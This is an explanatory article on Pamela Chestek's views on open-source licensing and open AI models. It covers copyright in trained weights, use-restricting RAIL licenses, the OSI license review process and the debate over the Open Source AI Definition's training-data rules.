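# Pamela Chestek on open-source licensing and the definition of open AI models

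## Who Pamela Chestek is and how open-source licenses work

Pamela Chestek is an American lawyer who works on trademarks, copyright and open-source software licensing. From 2019 to 2025 she sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that approves software licenses as open source. She chaired its license committee for most of that time. An open-source license gives the public permission to use, study, change and share a work, on terms that meet the OSI's ten criteria, the Open Source Definition (OSD).

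Those licenses and criteria were written for software. Developers now put the same licenses on AI models, whose behavior depends on numbers called weights, which the model learns in training and no programmer writes. Since 2022, Chestek has spoken publicly about whether the old legal tools work for AI models and what a developer must share before calling a model open.

### Career and offices

Chestek has worked in open source since 2008, first at the Linux company Red Hat and then as principal of her own firm, Chestek Legal, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Pamela Chestek*, a candidate page for the OSI board. She was already working on trademarks at Red Hat. *Fedora, open source trademarks and FUD* (Kerner, 2009) reports on a session she led about how Fedora, Red Hat's community Linux project, should protect its name. She has also held in-house jobs at Reebok and Progress Software,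 according to FOSDEM's *Pamela Chestek*, a speaker biography from the free-software conference in Brussels. She holds a specialist certification in trademark law and writes *Property, Intangible*, a blog on intellectual property cases. LexLab's *Pamela Chestek* also lists a research fellowship at LexLab, part of the law school UC Law San Francisco, and membership in the American Law Institute.

She joined the OSI board on April 1, 2019, in one of the seats that the OSI's affiliate organizations fill by an advisory vote. The GNOME Foundation, the nonprofit behind a widely used Linux desktop, later proposed her for another term. Directors may serve at most six years in a row. The OSI's *OSI Board of Directors* gives March 31, 2025 as the end of her term, and an OSI alumni list has the same month. In October 2025 she told an audience, "My term on the board has ended", and the OSI's write-up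 of that talk, *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), describes her as an emeritus board member.

The date she stopped being license chair is less clear. The Open Source Initiative's *Board of Directors* list from about April 2024 still has her in the post, and the alumni list names Josh Berkus as a later license chair. She was on the board when the OSI published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, and had been off it for about a year or more when the OpenMDW license for AI models came up for review in 2026.

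Much of what she said in public while she held office was her own opinion. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) allows directors to argue about licenses in a personal capacity and expects them to use a non-OSI email address when they do. The OSI's *Copyright, selfie monkeys, the hand of God* includes a notice that speakers on the OSI podcast where she discussed AI and copyright gave their personal views, not those of organizations they belonged to.

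### Copyright, permission and copyleft

Copyright gives a program's author exclusive rights, chiefly to copy the program, modify it, and distribute the original or modified versions. Anyone else needs permission to do these things unless the law provides an exception. A license is that permission, and an open-source license gives it in advance to the whole public, with conditions. A user who ignores the conditions has no permission, and the author can sue for infringement.

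Permissive licenses, such as the BSD and MIT licenses, usually require only that the author's notice and the license text stay with the code. Under a copyleft license, as Chestek explains it, someone who modifies the software or combines it with other software must also distribute the result under the same license. Suppose a manufacturer adds features to a program under the GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known copyleft license, and sells devices that contain it. The manufacturer must offer its version to customers under the GPL, including the source code. If it refuses, it is distributing someone else's code without permission. The author thus uses the exclusive rights of copyright to keep later versions open, an arrangement that the program of Open Source Summit Europe (2026) called a "simple, elegant legal hack".

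The condition applies only to software that forms a single work with the GPL code, not to a separate program that ships on the same disk. Copyleft licenses can also be incompatible with each other. Versions 2 and 3 of the GPL each require a combined work to be released under that version's terms, so a developer cannot merge code licensed only under version 2 with code licensed only under version 3. Chestek pointed out in her 2025 talk that no American court has settled such compatibility questions, and that developers rely on shared norms and interpretations.

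Open-source licenses may be enforceable under contract law as well as copyright. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, sued the television maker Vizio for the source code of GPL components in its sets. It sued as a buyer of a television, not as a copyright holder, on the theory that the license is a contract made partly for the buyer's benefit. Chestek thought a win could let many more people enforce open-source licenses. The theory is attractive for AI because such a claim might not require the plaintiff to own a copyright. But unlike copyright, which applies to everyone, a contract generally binds only those who have agreed to it, so it may not bind someone who gets a copy from a third party.

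Her talk also covered defensive termination, a clause in some newer licenses under which a user who sues someone for patent infringement over the software loses the license to it. The clause is meant to discourage patent suits within the community.

### What the Open Source Definition demands

The OSD is based on guidelines that Debian, a volunteer-run Linux distribution, wrote for its own use. The OSD's text has not changed since 2007. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists each criterion with a rationale, and three of the criteria come up repeatedly in disputes over AI.

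Criterion 2 requires a program to include its source code, the human-readable text from which a computer produces a running program. The source code must be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify ...". Deliberately obscured code and the intermediate output of a translator do not qualify. The criterion exists because people cannot improve a program they cannot readily change.

Criterion 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group. Criterion 6 forbids a license from restricting use in a specific field of endeavor, with business and genetic research as its examples. According to the annotation, its main purpose was to stop licenses that exclude commercial users, and Chestek says the OSI will never approve a license for non-commercial use only. But the wording is much broader than that purpose, and it also rules out licenses that ban use in weapons work or surveillance.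 A license may warn users about export controls and remind them to obey the law, but the OSI does not let it include those controls in its own terms, even though they are already law.

### How the OSI reviews a license

A license can satisfy all of this on a quick reading and still contain a trap, so the OSI puts each candidate through public debate. The steps are in the Open Source Initiative's *The License Review process* (2006), a page last revised in March 2024:

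1. The submitter posts the license to the license-review list, a public mailing list that anyone may join, and affirms that it complies with the OSD, naming criteria 3, 5, 6 and 9 in particular. (Criterion 3 protects modified versions and criterion 9 protects other software distributed alongside.)
2. List members comment. The text stays fixed during the debate. A submitter who wants to change it withdraws the license and submits a new version.
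3. A decision normally falls due after 60 days, or 30 days after a revised version if that is later. The license committee looks for consensus and can extend the debate if it finds none.
4. The committee's chair sends a recommendation to the board and copies the list. The board votes, and the chair reports the result.

No single person, not even a board member, can approve or reject a license. The chair therefore judges what conclusion a discussion has reached but cannot decide the outcome. As chair, Chestek began publishing formal summaries of what participants on the list had concluded about each candidate license and why they did or did not recommend approval.

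She also presented the largest recent revision of the license review process. According to the trade site FOSS Force (2023), the OSI set up a License Review Working Group in 2020 to reconsider the criteria, procedure and categories for licenses. In January 2023 Chestek, signing as chair of the license committee, released the group's recommendations for four months of public comment. One complaint behind them was that submitters could not tell how much weight mailing list comments carried, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The License Review working group asks for community input on its recommendations*.

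The group's main proposal was to treat old and new licenses differently. A "legacy" license, in use for at least five years by more than twenty projects under unrelated maintainers, need only meet the OSD, and reviewers consider its text as written. A new license must also be reusable by any licensor without changes, must not structurally favor the licensor over licensees, must contain no ambiguity that has a material effect, and must fill a gap that existing licenses leave. Licensees must also be able to comply with it on the day it is submitted. The group's example of a license that failed this last requirement was the Server Side Public License, whose copyleft extends so far that, in the group's view, nobody could currently comply with it.

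The board approved a set of recommendations, and the Open Source Initiative's *How the OSI checks if new licenses comply with the Open Source* announced that the new process was live. The current page repeats the standards for new licenses almost word for word. Other parts of the project stalled or were dropped. The group did not get to the question of removing approved licenses from the list and left it for a separate body. The 2024 page still describes a planned system of descriptive tags as unavailable. Reviews still happen on an email list, which the Open Source Initiative's *License Review Process Update* had called "suboptimal" for that purpose.

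Even with written standards, review still depends on judgment. The current page allows a license to be rejected if the list's consensus is that it fails to ensure software freedom, even if nobody can name the criterion it breaks. That discretion protects against clever drafting that no rule foresaw, but it also leaves submitters with less to argue against, especially for new kinds of licenses, where reviewers have few precedents. Chestek's 2025 talk included an ongoing example, ModelGo, a family of licenses written for AI models that had already gone through several rewrites. She described the list's reviewers as some of the best contract analysts she had worked with, and stressed that a license is hard to change once people have released software under it.

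### The "Deep Dive: AI" series

The OSI began its own study of AI in 2022, under the name "Deep Dive: AI". Its *Welcome to Deep Dive AI* (2022) explained that AI systems were putting pressure on concepts such as "program" and "source code", on which the OSD depends. The OSI planned a podcast, a set of panels and a written report.

Chestek's interview was the first episode of the Open Source Initiative's *Deep Dive* podcast season (2022). According to the podcast's feed, it came out on August 16, 2022, after a trailer on July 26. Four more episodes followed by early September, and a bonus episode in February 2023. Chestek took part again on October 18, 2022, in the panel on law, with Danish Contractor, who chaired an initiative for "responsible AI" licenses; Jennifer Lee of the American Civil Liberties Union of Washington; and Adrin Jalali, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, which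 hosts AI models.

The 2023 series was separate and had a narrower aim, which was to work out what "open source AI" should mean. The Open Source Initiative's *Deep Dive* (2023) describes a plan for 17 webinars with 34 speakers. It credits 34 authors, and Chestek is not among them. The webinars ran from September 26 to October 12 and led up to a day of sessions on October 17 at All Things Open, a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. The conference schedule (All Things Open, 2023) lists Chestek for a planned 45-minute talk on the OSI's track at 11:30 that morning. Its title, "Open Source 201", suggests that the subject was licensing in general. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, and the facilitator Mer Joyce led the working sessions on a draft AI definition later that day.

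### The parts of an AI release

A recurring difficulty in these events was that an AI release has several parts. It can include code for training and running the model, the weights, the training data, and documentation, such as a description of how the developers built and tested the model. The developer may publish all or only some of these, and the law treats them differently.

Code is the easy case because people write it, copyright covers it, and software licenses work for it as they always have. Documentation is ordinary writing, so copyright covers it too, but a license with terms about source code and compiled programs is an awkward fit.

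Training data is harder because the answer depends on what the data are. In the 2022 legal panel transcribed in the Open Source Initiative's *Focusing on legal aspects of AI*, Chestek contrasted artwork, which copyright plainly protects, with weather readings. No single reading is copyrightable, but a collection of them may have what she called a "very thin" copyright, which covers only how someone selected and arranged the data. A license on that collection may therefore control very little. A license on a collection of artwork can grant only the rights the compiler holds, and the artists may have given the compiler none.

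Weights fit open-source licenses worst of all. Maffulli (2022), in *We're exploring the role of Open Source in AI*, placed the trained model somewhere between traditional software and pure data. Two of the 2023 speakers, Ivo Emanuilov and Jutta Suksi, argued that a learned model is not strictly a computer program and falls largely outside what most open-source licenses were written to cover. If copyright does not cover the weights, no exclusive right supports a copyleft condition on them.

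Even if copyright did apply, a second difficulty would remain. Mary Hardy, a lawyer at Microsoft, said in the 2023 series that licenses such as the GPL are ambiguous about a model's "preferred form" for modification. A developer can usually adapt a model to a new task by training the weights further, but needs the data and the training code to remove a flaw that came from the data or to study the flaw's origin. Mo Zhou, a Debian developer and a guest in the 2022 podcast season, said that free software of this kind has to come with its training data. On the other view, the weights are enough, so a company can meet the source-code criterion while keeping its data secret.

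A license also doesn't determine which parts of a model the developer leaves out. In the 2023 series, Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands, presented a way to measure how much developers release. They rated chat models on more than ten features, including source code, training data, weights, scientific documentation and licensing. BLOOMZ, a model from an open research collaboration, came out as a "paragon of openness", and Meta's Llama 2 as the least open of the models that their makers called open. Their scale has many grades, while the OSI's license review only approves or rejects a license's text. Users can rely on an approved license to know what its terms allow, but they still have to look at the release to see what it contains.

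## Whether a trained model can be copyrighted

In 2022 Chestek thought that a trained model probably could not be copyrighted in the United States. She explained why in her podcast interview with Stefano Maffulli, transcribed in the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 1*. She limited her argument to American law because she expected that other countries might treat the question quite differently.

### The argument from authorship

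American copyright protects only works created by humans. Chestek's examples of works that fail this test were a self-portrait that a monkey took with a photographer's camera and a text that its claimant attributed to the Holy Spirit. A work must also be original and show some creativity. The Copyright Office does refuse to register works on this ground, and once turned down Chestek's application for a well-known monumental sculpture. Yet photographs easily get protection even when the photographer only pressed a button.

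Using a machine does not by itself rule out copyright, since many artists work with graphics programs. Chestek read out a test from the Copyright Office's registration manual that dates to the 1960s. Under it, a work qualifies if a human basically created it and the computer only assisted, but not if the machine conceived and carried out the elements that make it a work of authorship, such as its expression or the selection and arrangement of its material.

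Chestek then applied this to machine learning. People write the training software, and copyright covers it. The developer runs data through that software to produce the model. She thought the result of running data through an algorithm was probably not copyrightable. She was less sure about software that changes itself as it learns, because it becomes hard to separate what a person wrote from what a machine wrote.

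Spending heavily on data, computing and tuning does not by itself give a company copyright in the resulting model. The Supreme Court has held that hard work, or "sweat of the brow", does not earn a copyright without creativity. Chestek expected people to find this difficult to accept, and she acknowledged that the law might change.

### Spam filters and anthologies

Maffulli applied the argument to SpamAssassin, a free program that filters email. The user gives it samples of spam and wanted mail, and the program works out rules for telling them apart. Those rules are a small trained model. Debian distributes the program but usually not the models, since each user gets different spam. Chestek said the creative work was in the program. Users who feed it their mail make no artistic or creative choices, so the model would tend to fall outside copyright.

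She then gave the argument "an aggressive lawyer" would make for the other side, which relies on the copyright that can exist in selecting and arranging material. An editor who publishes every poem a poet wrote has no copyright in the collection, because including everything involved no creative choice. But if the editor picks only the poems about sadness and orders them from happiest to saddest, that may be creative enough for a copyright in the selection and order, though not in the poems.

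On this reasoning, a user who trains the filter on every message received last year is like the first editor, while one who picks messages using their own judgment of what counts as spam is more like the second and could claim the model as the product of that judgment. Chestek said she would make this argument but did not know how successful it would be.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, raise two problems with the argument that selecting training data makes a model copyrightable. First, large developers seldom select data by hand. They mostly collect and filter it automatically, often starting from Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages. Taking whatever is available on the internet involves no more selection than compiling a complete anthology.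 Second, any copyright would cover only deliberate, individual filtering decisions.

The other weak point is that the selection has to still be visible in the model. A reader of the sadness anthology can see which poems the editor chose, but nobody can tell from a file of weights which training data was chosen. Some training examples may affect the weights strongly and others hardly at all. To count as a derivative work, the model would also have to be substantially similar to a particular original, which Henderson and Lemley think will rarely be true. Chestek's argument for the other side is therefore strongest for a small, hand-picked dataset, and even then the copyright may cover only the dataset, not the weights.

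### What American law has settled

Since 2022, American authorities have confirmed Chestek's starting point, but in decisions about AI outputs rather than trained models. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concludes that copyright does not cover material an AI system generates on its own, and that with current technology a prompt does not give the user enough control to count as an author. A person can still claim copyright in their own work where it remains perceptible in an output, or in their creative arrangement or modification of outputs. Jones Day's *Copyrightability of AI Outputs* (2025) notes that picking one output from several is not enough. A developer that trains several versions of a model and keeps the best one might face the same objection.

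According to Linklaters' *Copyrightability of AI Generated Materials and US Copyright Law*, the Office also applied the rule about effort, treating the time and expense of revising prompts as irrelevant. But the Office's report addresses only outputs. A background passage defines a model as computer code plus weights, and the report draws no conclusion about who, if anyone, owns the weights.

The leading court case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, has a similar gap. In 2019, Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture made by his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", naming the system as the sole author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025. Circuit Judge Millett (2025) reasoned that the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human, since it bases the length of copyright on the author's lifetime and provides for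 the author's widow or widower and children.

Thaler had also argued that he was the author himself, because he had made and used the machine. The court did not decide this, since he had failed to raise it before the Copyright Office. A company that wanted to register its model's weights would need this argument, because it would claim that its engineers, not the training software, were the authors and that the software was their tool. Millett noted that the human-authorship rule does allow copyright in works that people make with AI. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on March 2, 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026), the Court can still consider human authorship in a later case.

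Argument by analogy is still the best guide for weights themselves. Henderson and Lemley think copyright does not protect weights in most cases. The Copyright Office had compared a person who writes prompts to a client instructing an artist, and they think the comparison fits training equally well. Developers choose the data and the method, but the training process sets the individual numbers. The Copyright Act also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights arguably fall within that exclusion because their purpose is to turn an input into an output.

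Model weights can reasonably be compared to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Copying object code infringes copyright even though people cannot read it, and anyone who downloads a model copies the whole file. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code translates text that programmers wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. The software that runs a model is probably copyrighted, but this helps the developer little, because users can usually run the same weights with other software.

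Chestek's conclusion still seems the more likely one in the United States. Her premise about human authors is now well established, but applying it to weights is still a prediction.

### Protection without an author

The law differs in other countries, as she expected. The European Union has a database right, separate from copyright, for those who make a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents. It rewards much of the effort that doesn't count under American copyright law. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?*, a January 2024 blog post, argues for applying the right to weights.

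A database, for this purpose, is a systematic collection of independent items that users can retrieve one by one. A file of weights arguably fits, since a simple search can find any single number in it, even if the number means nothing to a human reader. The investment condition is harder to meet. The EU's Court of Justice counts money spent on collecting existing material, but not money spent on creating new material, and training seems to create the weights. According to the post, weights represent information already in the training data, so training only organizes it. This is a stretch, because nobody could have found those numbers in that form before training.

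If the argument succeeded, protection would last 15 years, and substantial retraining could start a new term. The developer could control modified versions as well as copies, so conditions in an open-source license would have some legal force. But only people and companies based in the EU qualify for protection, so a copyleft condition might be enforceable in the EU for a French company's model but not for an American company's.

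A Chinese court has ruled directly on a model that turns pictures into comic-style images. *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026), an OECD record, describes how another company used the model's structure and parameters without permission. The National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that on March 31, 2025, the court protected the model's owner, Douyin, under unfair-competition law but not under copyright law. The ruling supports Chestek on copyright, but it also means that a competitor may be liable for how it got a model that copyright doesn't protect.

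### What happens to copyleft and control

Chestek said that in the United States, works can have no copyright protection, and then "everybody gets to use it". She thought this might be a very good outcome for open source. Copyleft was a workaround for copyright covering software, which perhaps it never should have. Without copyright in models, the workaround might be unnecessary. But she also saw a drawback, because a license would no longer be "an instrument of control for purposes of good".

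A manufacturer that adds features to a GPL program has to share them with customers. If the program were instead a model not protected by copyright, the manufacturer could train it further, sell devices that run the result and keep the new weights secret. The original developer would have no copyright claim, and nobody would have a right to the improved model, though everyone could still use the original.

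McCoy Smith, an open-source lawyer, took up this problem in a talk for the Open Source Initiative's 2023 series. In the talk, which appears in *Copyright*, he examined whether copyright or any other intellectual property can keep AI open as copyright licensing keeps software open. He treated the law on what happens between a model's input and its output as unresolved. He discussed new legislation, contracts and public pledges as possible substitutes, though only legislation could bind everyone as copyright does.

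Chestek expected companies to seek control by means other than copyright, chiefly by restricting access. Most of the art in a museum is too old for copyright, but the museum can still ban photography as a condition of entry. A software company can likewise withhold a program until the customer pays, or keep it on its own servers and let customers use it through an online portal. Chestek thought the cloud made this kind of control much easier. She also described a client that does machine-learning work for another company, which might forbid the client to use its data for anyone else. She suspected that developers would then retrain on very similar data, much as proprietary software companies keep rewriting the same programs.

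The museum's method works as long as the company controls access to the model. Once the company publishes the weights, people can share copies without the conditions. Users who download Meta's Llama models from the official source must click to accept the terms, but Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly re-upload open models with the license changed or missing. Meta at first sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies of Llama, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices. A contract claim may fail even against someone who accepted the terms, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would recreate a copyright where none exists. A company that wants control therefore has a reason not to release its weights at all, and withholding them would be a poor result for open source.

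### Whether training data can taint a model

Chestek told Maffulli that the datasets troubled her more than the models, and that she "can't get past the dataset". Many datasets contain photographs and other copyrighted works, and a developer often does not know whether the owners gave permission. She asked whether a lack of permission taints the model, and whether such a model is safe to use if someone releases it under the MIT license, but she had no answer.

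Her worry is separate from whether the developer owns the model. Even if nobody owns the weights, they could still infringe a photographer's copyright, for instance if they contain a copy of the photograph. The developer's license would not protect users from that claim. Open-weight licenses such as MIT and Apache typically disclaim all responsibility, according to Reed Smith's *Who's Liable If Your AI Model Generates Infringing Content*, while many providers of closed models promise to cover customers who are sued over outputs. Users of open models therefore carry more of the risk.

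The two questions would overlap if a developer trained a model to memorize works it owns and then claimed the model as a stored copy of them. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would try this, because copyright owners use the same theory to argue that AI models are illegal.

On August 26, 2026, four years after the interview, Chestek wrote to the license-review list that it would still be a number of years before there was a clear answer on whether training on open-source code was lawful. Smith (2026), in *For Approval*, replied that there were now more than 100 lawsuits over AI training in the United States alone.

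### Licensing something that may have no owner

Near the end of the 2022 interview, Chestek raised a drawback of licensing material that copyright may not cover. When people are unsure whether copyright covers something and want others to use it, they add a license to make the permission clear. But the license also implies that the material has an owner and that users need permission. If everyone does this, people will assume that less material is free to use.

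In August 2026, when the list was debating OpenMDW, the Linux Foundation's license for AI models, John Colagioia raised an objection close to Chestek's 2022 argument. Colagioia, a newcomer to the list and not a lawyer, wrote in *For Approval* (2026) that models fail to qualify for copyright for two reasons: they are essentially lists of mathematical formulas, and humans do not make them. He asked what rights the license grants if that is so. He also worried that a developer who licensed a model it did not own might be breaking the law against fraudulent copyright notices.

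In an August 30 reply, Chestek (2026, *For Approval*) wrote that OpenMDW covers a model together with related materials, some of which are likely to be copyrightable. The license also grants database rights, which may apply to models, and a general permission to use everything in the release. She added, "We don't know yet what, if any, legal regime might protect models." She said it might be difficult to bind users to an open-source license for a model, but she did not think that was a reason to dismiss the license out of hand. She called the fraud argument an overreach because the offense requires fraudulent intent and the legal status of models is unclear.

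Colagioia thanked her the next day but was not persuaded, and said that her uncertainty about what protects models worried him.

Her reply is compatible with her 2022 view that American copyright probably does not cover models, because in 2026 she was discussing a license for use in every country, including those with a database right. A developer can also grant whatever rights it has without claiming to have any, so OpenMDW can be useful even if the weights turn out to be free for anyone to use. Her reply fits less well with her warning, because a user who finds a license on a model will still tend to assume that the model needs one, whatever lawyers think. In 2022 she accepted that there are good reasons to license things of uncertain status but insisted that doing so has a downside, which she did not mention when she gave the reasons to Colagioia.

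## Restrictions on use and the Open Source AI Definition

Some model developers want their licenses to forbid harmful uses. Chestek rejected this idea in her 2022 interview on the Open Source Initiative's podcast. She said she had always been clear that people could use open-source software for evil. "Maybe I'm too rigid in my thinking," she added, but she could not see "any way to draw a different line for models".

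Chestek reasoned that nobody can reliably draw a line between good and evil uses. The OSI already refuses to distinguish commercial from non-commercial use, partly because that boundary is so hard to define, and she thought the question of good and evil was "insoluble". The OSI therefore had to avoid value judgments about how people use software.

Chestek was uneasy about this. Developers had built some models from flawed databases, and she expected those models to do harm. She said "a big part of me" wished the OSI could declare their use inconsistent with its beliefs. She also found it "terrifying" that police and prisons relied on poorly tested tools to predict who would commit crimes.

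### The debate with Danish Contractor

Two months later, Chestek debated the point with Danish Contractor on the OSI's legal panel. Contractor favored responsible AI licenses (RAIL), which let people use, change and share a model except for certain purposes. According to the OSI's transcript, he thought AI needed such terms because it is harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can usually fix a known bug, but a developer whose model produces harmful text may only be able to suppress it, and retraining could break something else. He also argued that laws come slowly and cannot cover every use. He concluded that developers who know of a danger should write a restriction into the license, since otherwise they have no right to stop anyone.

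Chestek replied that a right to enforce is worth little if nobody uses it. Violations of the GPL are very common, but copyright holders rarely act, because a lawsuit is expensive and may achieve nothing. She thought people might fear the government more than a licensor.

Contractor pointed out that weak enforcement is a problem for every license, and for laws too. Many people who misuse a model do so out of ignorance, and a startup that finds its planned product on the list of forbidden uses will probably drop it. He gave the example of a sensor that fails to recognize some skin colors. The fault is a nuisance in a hand dryer, but in an automatic door for disabled people it shuts some of them out. A license term requiring more testing first would stop a well-meaning company from making that mistake.

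He was right that Chestek's objection would count against copyleft too. But a well-meaning company would also heed a plain warning. Adrin Jalali, the Hugging Face engineer on the panel, favored model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limits. He thought it was much easier to say what a model is for than to list everything it is not for. Contractor answered that a general text generator has no single intended use, so its developers can only list the harms they foresee.

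Chestek's other objection was that a use restriction lets one company or person, instead of society, decide what is acceptable. She asked the panel to imagine Oracle or a religious organization making that decision, and called the prospect "really frightening". This is the better of her two arguments, because it would hold even if licensors enforced their terms perfectly.

Chestek's position leaves open who should set limits on harmful uses. She asked Jennifer Lee, the civil-liberties advocate on the panel, who said that the people a technology harms seldom get to decide what counts as harm. Chestek wanted a government that regulated in the interest of its whole population but did not believe the United States had one, so her position leaves harmful uses to regulators she does not trust. She said she had no answer and called herself the least knowledgeable person on the panel. She also wondered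 whether the problem would fade as AI matured, as she thought earlier fears about the telephone and the car had.

### RAIL licenses and "responsible source"

In 2023 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) held a webinar on whether RAIL licenses should count as open source. The speakers were Contractor, the AI researcher Daniel McDuff, the open-source lawyer Luis Villa, and Jenny Lee. Chestek did not take part. According to the summary in the OSI's report, RAIL licenses were a response to companies and researchers releasing AI without enough thought for ethics. One inspiration was the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited the data of millions of Facebook users. The licenses' creators wanted the AI community to regulate itself and establish norms.

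The case for licenses that restrict use is strongest while the law still lags behind the technology. An open release makes a model available to everyone, including careless and malicious people, when the developer may be the only one who knows its weaknesses. Participants in the webinar also called for standard terms and for tools that help people comply with them. With standard terms, users would not have to read a different list of forbidden purposes for each model.

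A RAIL license cannot meet the OSD, however good the reasons for its restrictions, because criterion 6 forbids restricting fields of endeavor. The license for BLOOM, a language model from the research collaboration BigScience, restricts uses that its developers expected to be harmful. Contractor named election interference as a harm that the maker of a text generator could foresee, but a clause against it would violate criterion 6. The webinar's abstract put the license for Meta's Llama 2 in the same category as BLOOM's. The license for a later version, Llama 4, bans use within the European Union, so it also conflicts with criterion 5, which forbids discrimination against groups of people.

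The webinar summary mentions the compromise of reserving "open source" for unrestricted models and calling the others something like "responsible source". Developers could keep their restrictions, and users would not mistake the license for an open-source one. This would address Chestek's October 2024 complaint about "bespoke" licenses, which look like open-source licenses but may, for example, cap the number of users. Brockmeier (2024) reports in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* that she said such licenses extract value by "free-riding on the concept of open source". They also defeat the purpose of open source, because users can no longer adopt software without checking what they may do with it. A new name would not address her worry about one company deciding which uses are acceptable.

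Many developers still use the word "open" for restricted models. Gabriel Toscano, a Duke University student working with the OSI, examined about 20,000 models on Hugging Face, which he found by searching for "open" and "open source". According to the Open Source Initiative's write-up of his 2025 talk, nearly 60% of the models labeled "open" had no license. Custom licenses had a small but growing share. Many of them promise the freedom to use, study, modify and share, then take some of it back:

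- The license for Qwen, a widely used Chinese model family, limits use in products with more than 100 million active users.
- The licenses for DeepSeek and Grok include acceptable-use policies, often on a separate web page that the company can change later.

Because of how Toscano searched, his figures cannot show how many developers have chosen a different label.

### What the definition requires

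The board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) adopted version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on October 27, 2024. The text, which appears in the board's minutes, begins with four freedoms adapted from the Free Software Definition. Anyone may use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. RAIL licenses don't meet the definition because they restrict the purposes for which a system may be used.

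People also need the right materials to exercise these freedoms. The definition therefore requires the "preferred form" for modifying a system, as the OSD does for source code. For AI, this form has three parts.

The developer must release the complete code for training and running the system, including any code that processed or filtered the data, under an OSI-approved license. It must release the weights and other settings under "OSI-approved terms". It must describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system", but it does not have to release the data itself. The description must cover all the data, even data that nobody can share, and explain where it came from and how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it. The developer must also list every dataset that is public or available from a third party, even for a fee, and say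 where to get it.

A company that publishes only weights cannot call them "open source weights" under the definition, because it must also provide the code and data information behind them. The definition allows copyleft conditions.

Volunteers tested drafts of the definition on 13 systems. According to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required components. BLOOM failed only because its license restricted use. Contractor was one of BLOOM's two reviewers. Most of the volunteers could not finish their reviews because they could not find the documentation they needed. The OSI took this as a reason to keep certifying licenses rather than individual AI systems.

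### Whether weights need a license

The definition does not settle whether anyone can own weights. It says that weights "may be free by their nature" or may need a license or other legal instrument to make them free. The OSI expects the answer to become clearer as the legal system deals with more cases. This uncertainty may explain why the definition requires an OSI-approved "license" for code but only OSI-approved "terms" for weights.

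This is compatible with Chestek's view that American copyright probably does not cover weights. It also partly accommodates her concern about licensing things that nobody owns, since a developer could perhaps declare that it claims no rights in the weights. The text is unclear about weights that a developer publishes with no statement at all. Such weights might be free by their nature, but it is hard to see how they would come under OSI-approved terms. The minutes do not show who wrote or proposed the passage.

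### The dispute over training data

The main objection to the definition is that nobody can fully study or modify a system without its training data. The developer's description of the data could easily omit the flaw a researcher is looking for.

In *The Open Source AI Definition* (Gall, 2024), Julien Sobrier, a product manager at the security company Endor Labs, says a model is open only if the whole chain is available, including the training set. The New Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024) names Tom Callaway and Julia Ferraioli of Amazon Web Services among the early critics on this issue. Callaway wrote that the definition "damages every established understanding" of open source. Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy argued in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024) that the OSI had weakened the term it was supposed to protect.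 FOSS Force reports that Bruce Perens, who wrote the original OSD, would rather apply the OSD itself to AI.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) based its decision on votes by four groups of volunteers. Each group studied one AI system and voted on which components people need to use, study, modify and share it. The votes placed training data in the "maybe required" category. The OSI says it "arbitrarily" drew the line for required components just above that category, to test whether a definition without a data requirement would admit models that were clearly not open. Llama 2, Grok and Phi-2 still failed, and Pythia, whose training data faces a legal challenge in the United States, still passed. These results show that the definition sorts some well-known models as the OSI hoped, but not that people can study or repair a model without its data.

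Critics also called the vote undemocratic and the choice of volunteers biased. Two of the eight members of the Llama 2 group worked for Meta. Carlo Piana, then the OSI's board chair, defended the process as "thorough, inclusive and fair" in the announcement from the Open Source Initiative (2024).

Tracy Hinds, who succeeded Piana, told Gall that some people wanted more components than the definition requires and others thought the weights and the model's architecture were enough. In her view, the definition gives developers a meaningful right to fork a system, or develop their own version of it. She said the preferred form includes the training data "unless it's illegal to distribute". But the adopted text requires only a description of the data and a list of its sources, even if the developer could lawfully share the data. A rule matching Hinds's description would answer much of the criticism.

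Thierry Carrez, another director, argued that rebuilding a model is not a practical goal for open-source AI if only a few companies and governments can afford it, and that there are a growing number of cheaper ways to adapt one. A reader of Brockmeier's article replied that people can rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that these models help people understand how AI works. Cost is also a weak reason to withhold data from people who only want to inspect it, since searching a dataset costs far less than training on it. The OSI has a better case where the law prevents sharing, as it may with medical records, because if the definition required sharing the data, no model trained on such records could be open source.

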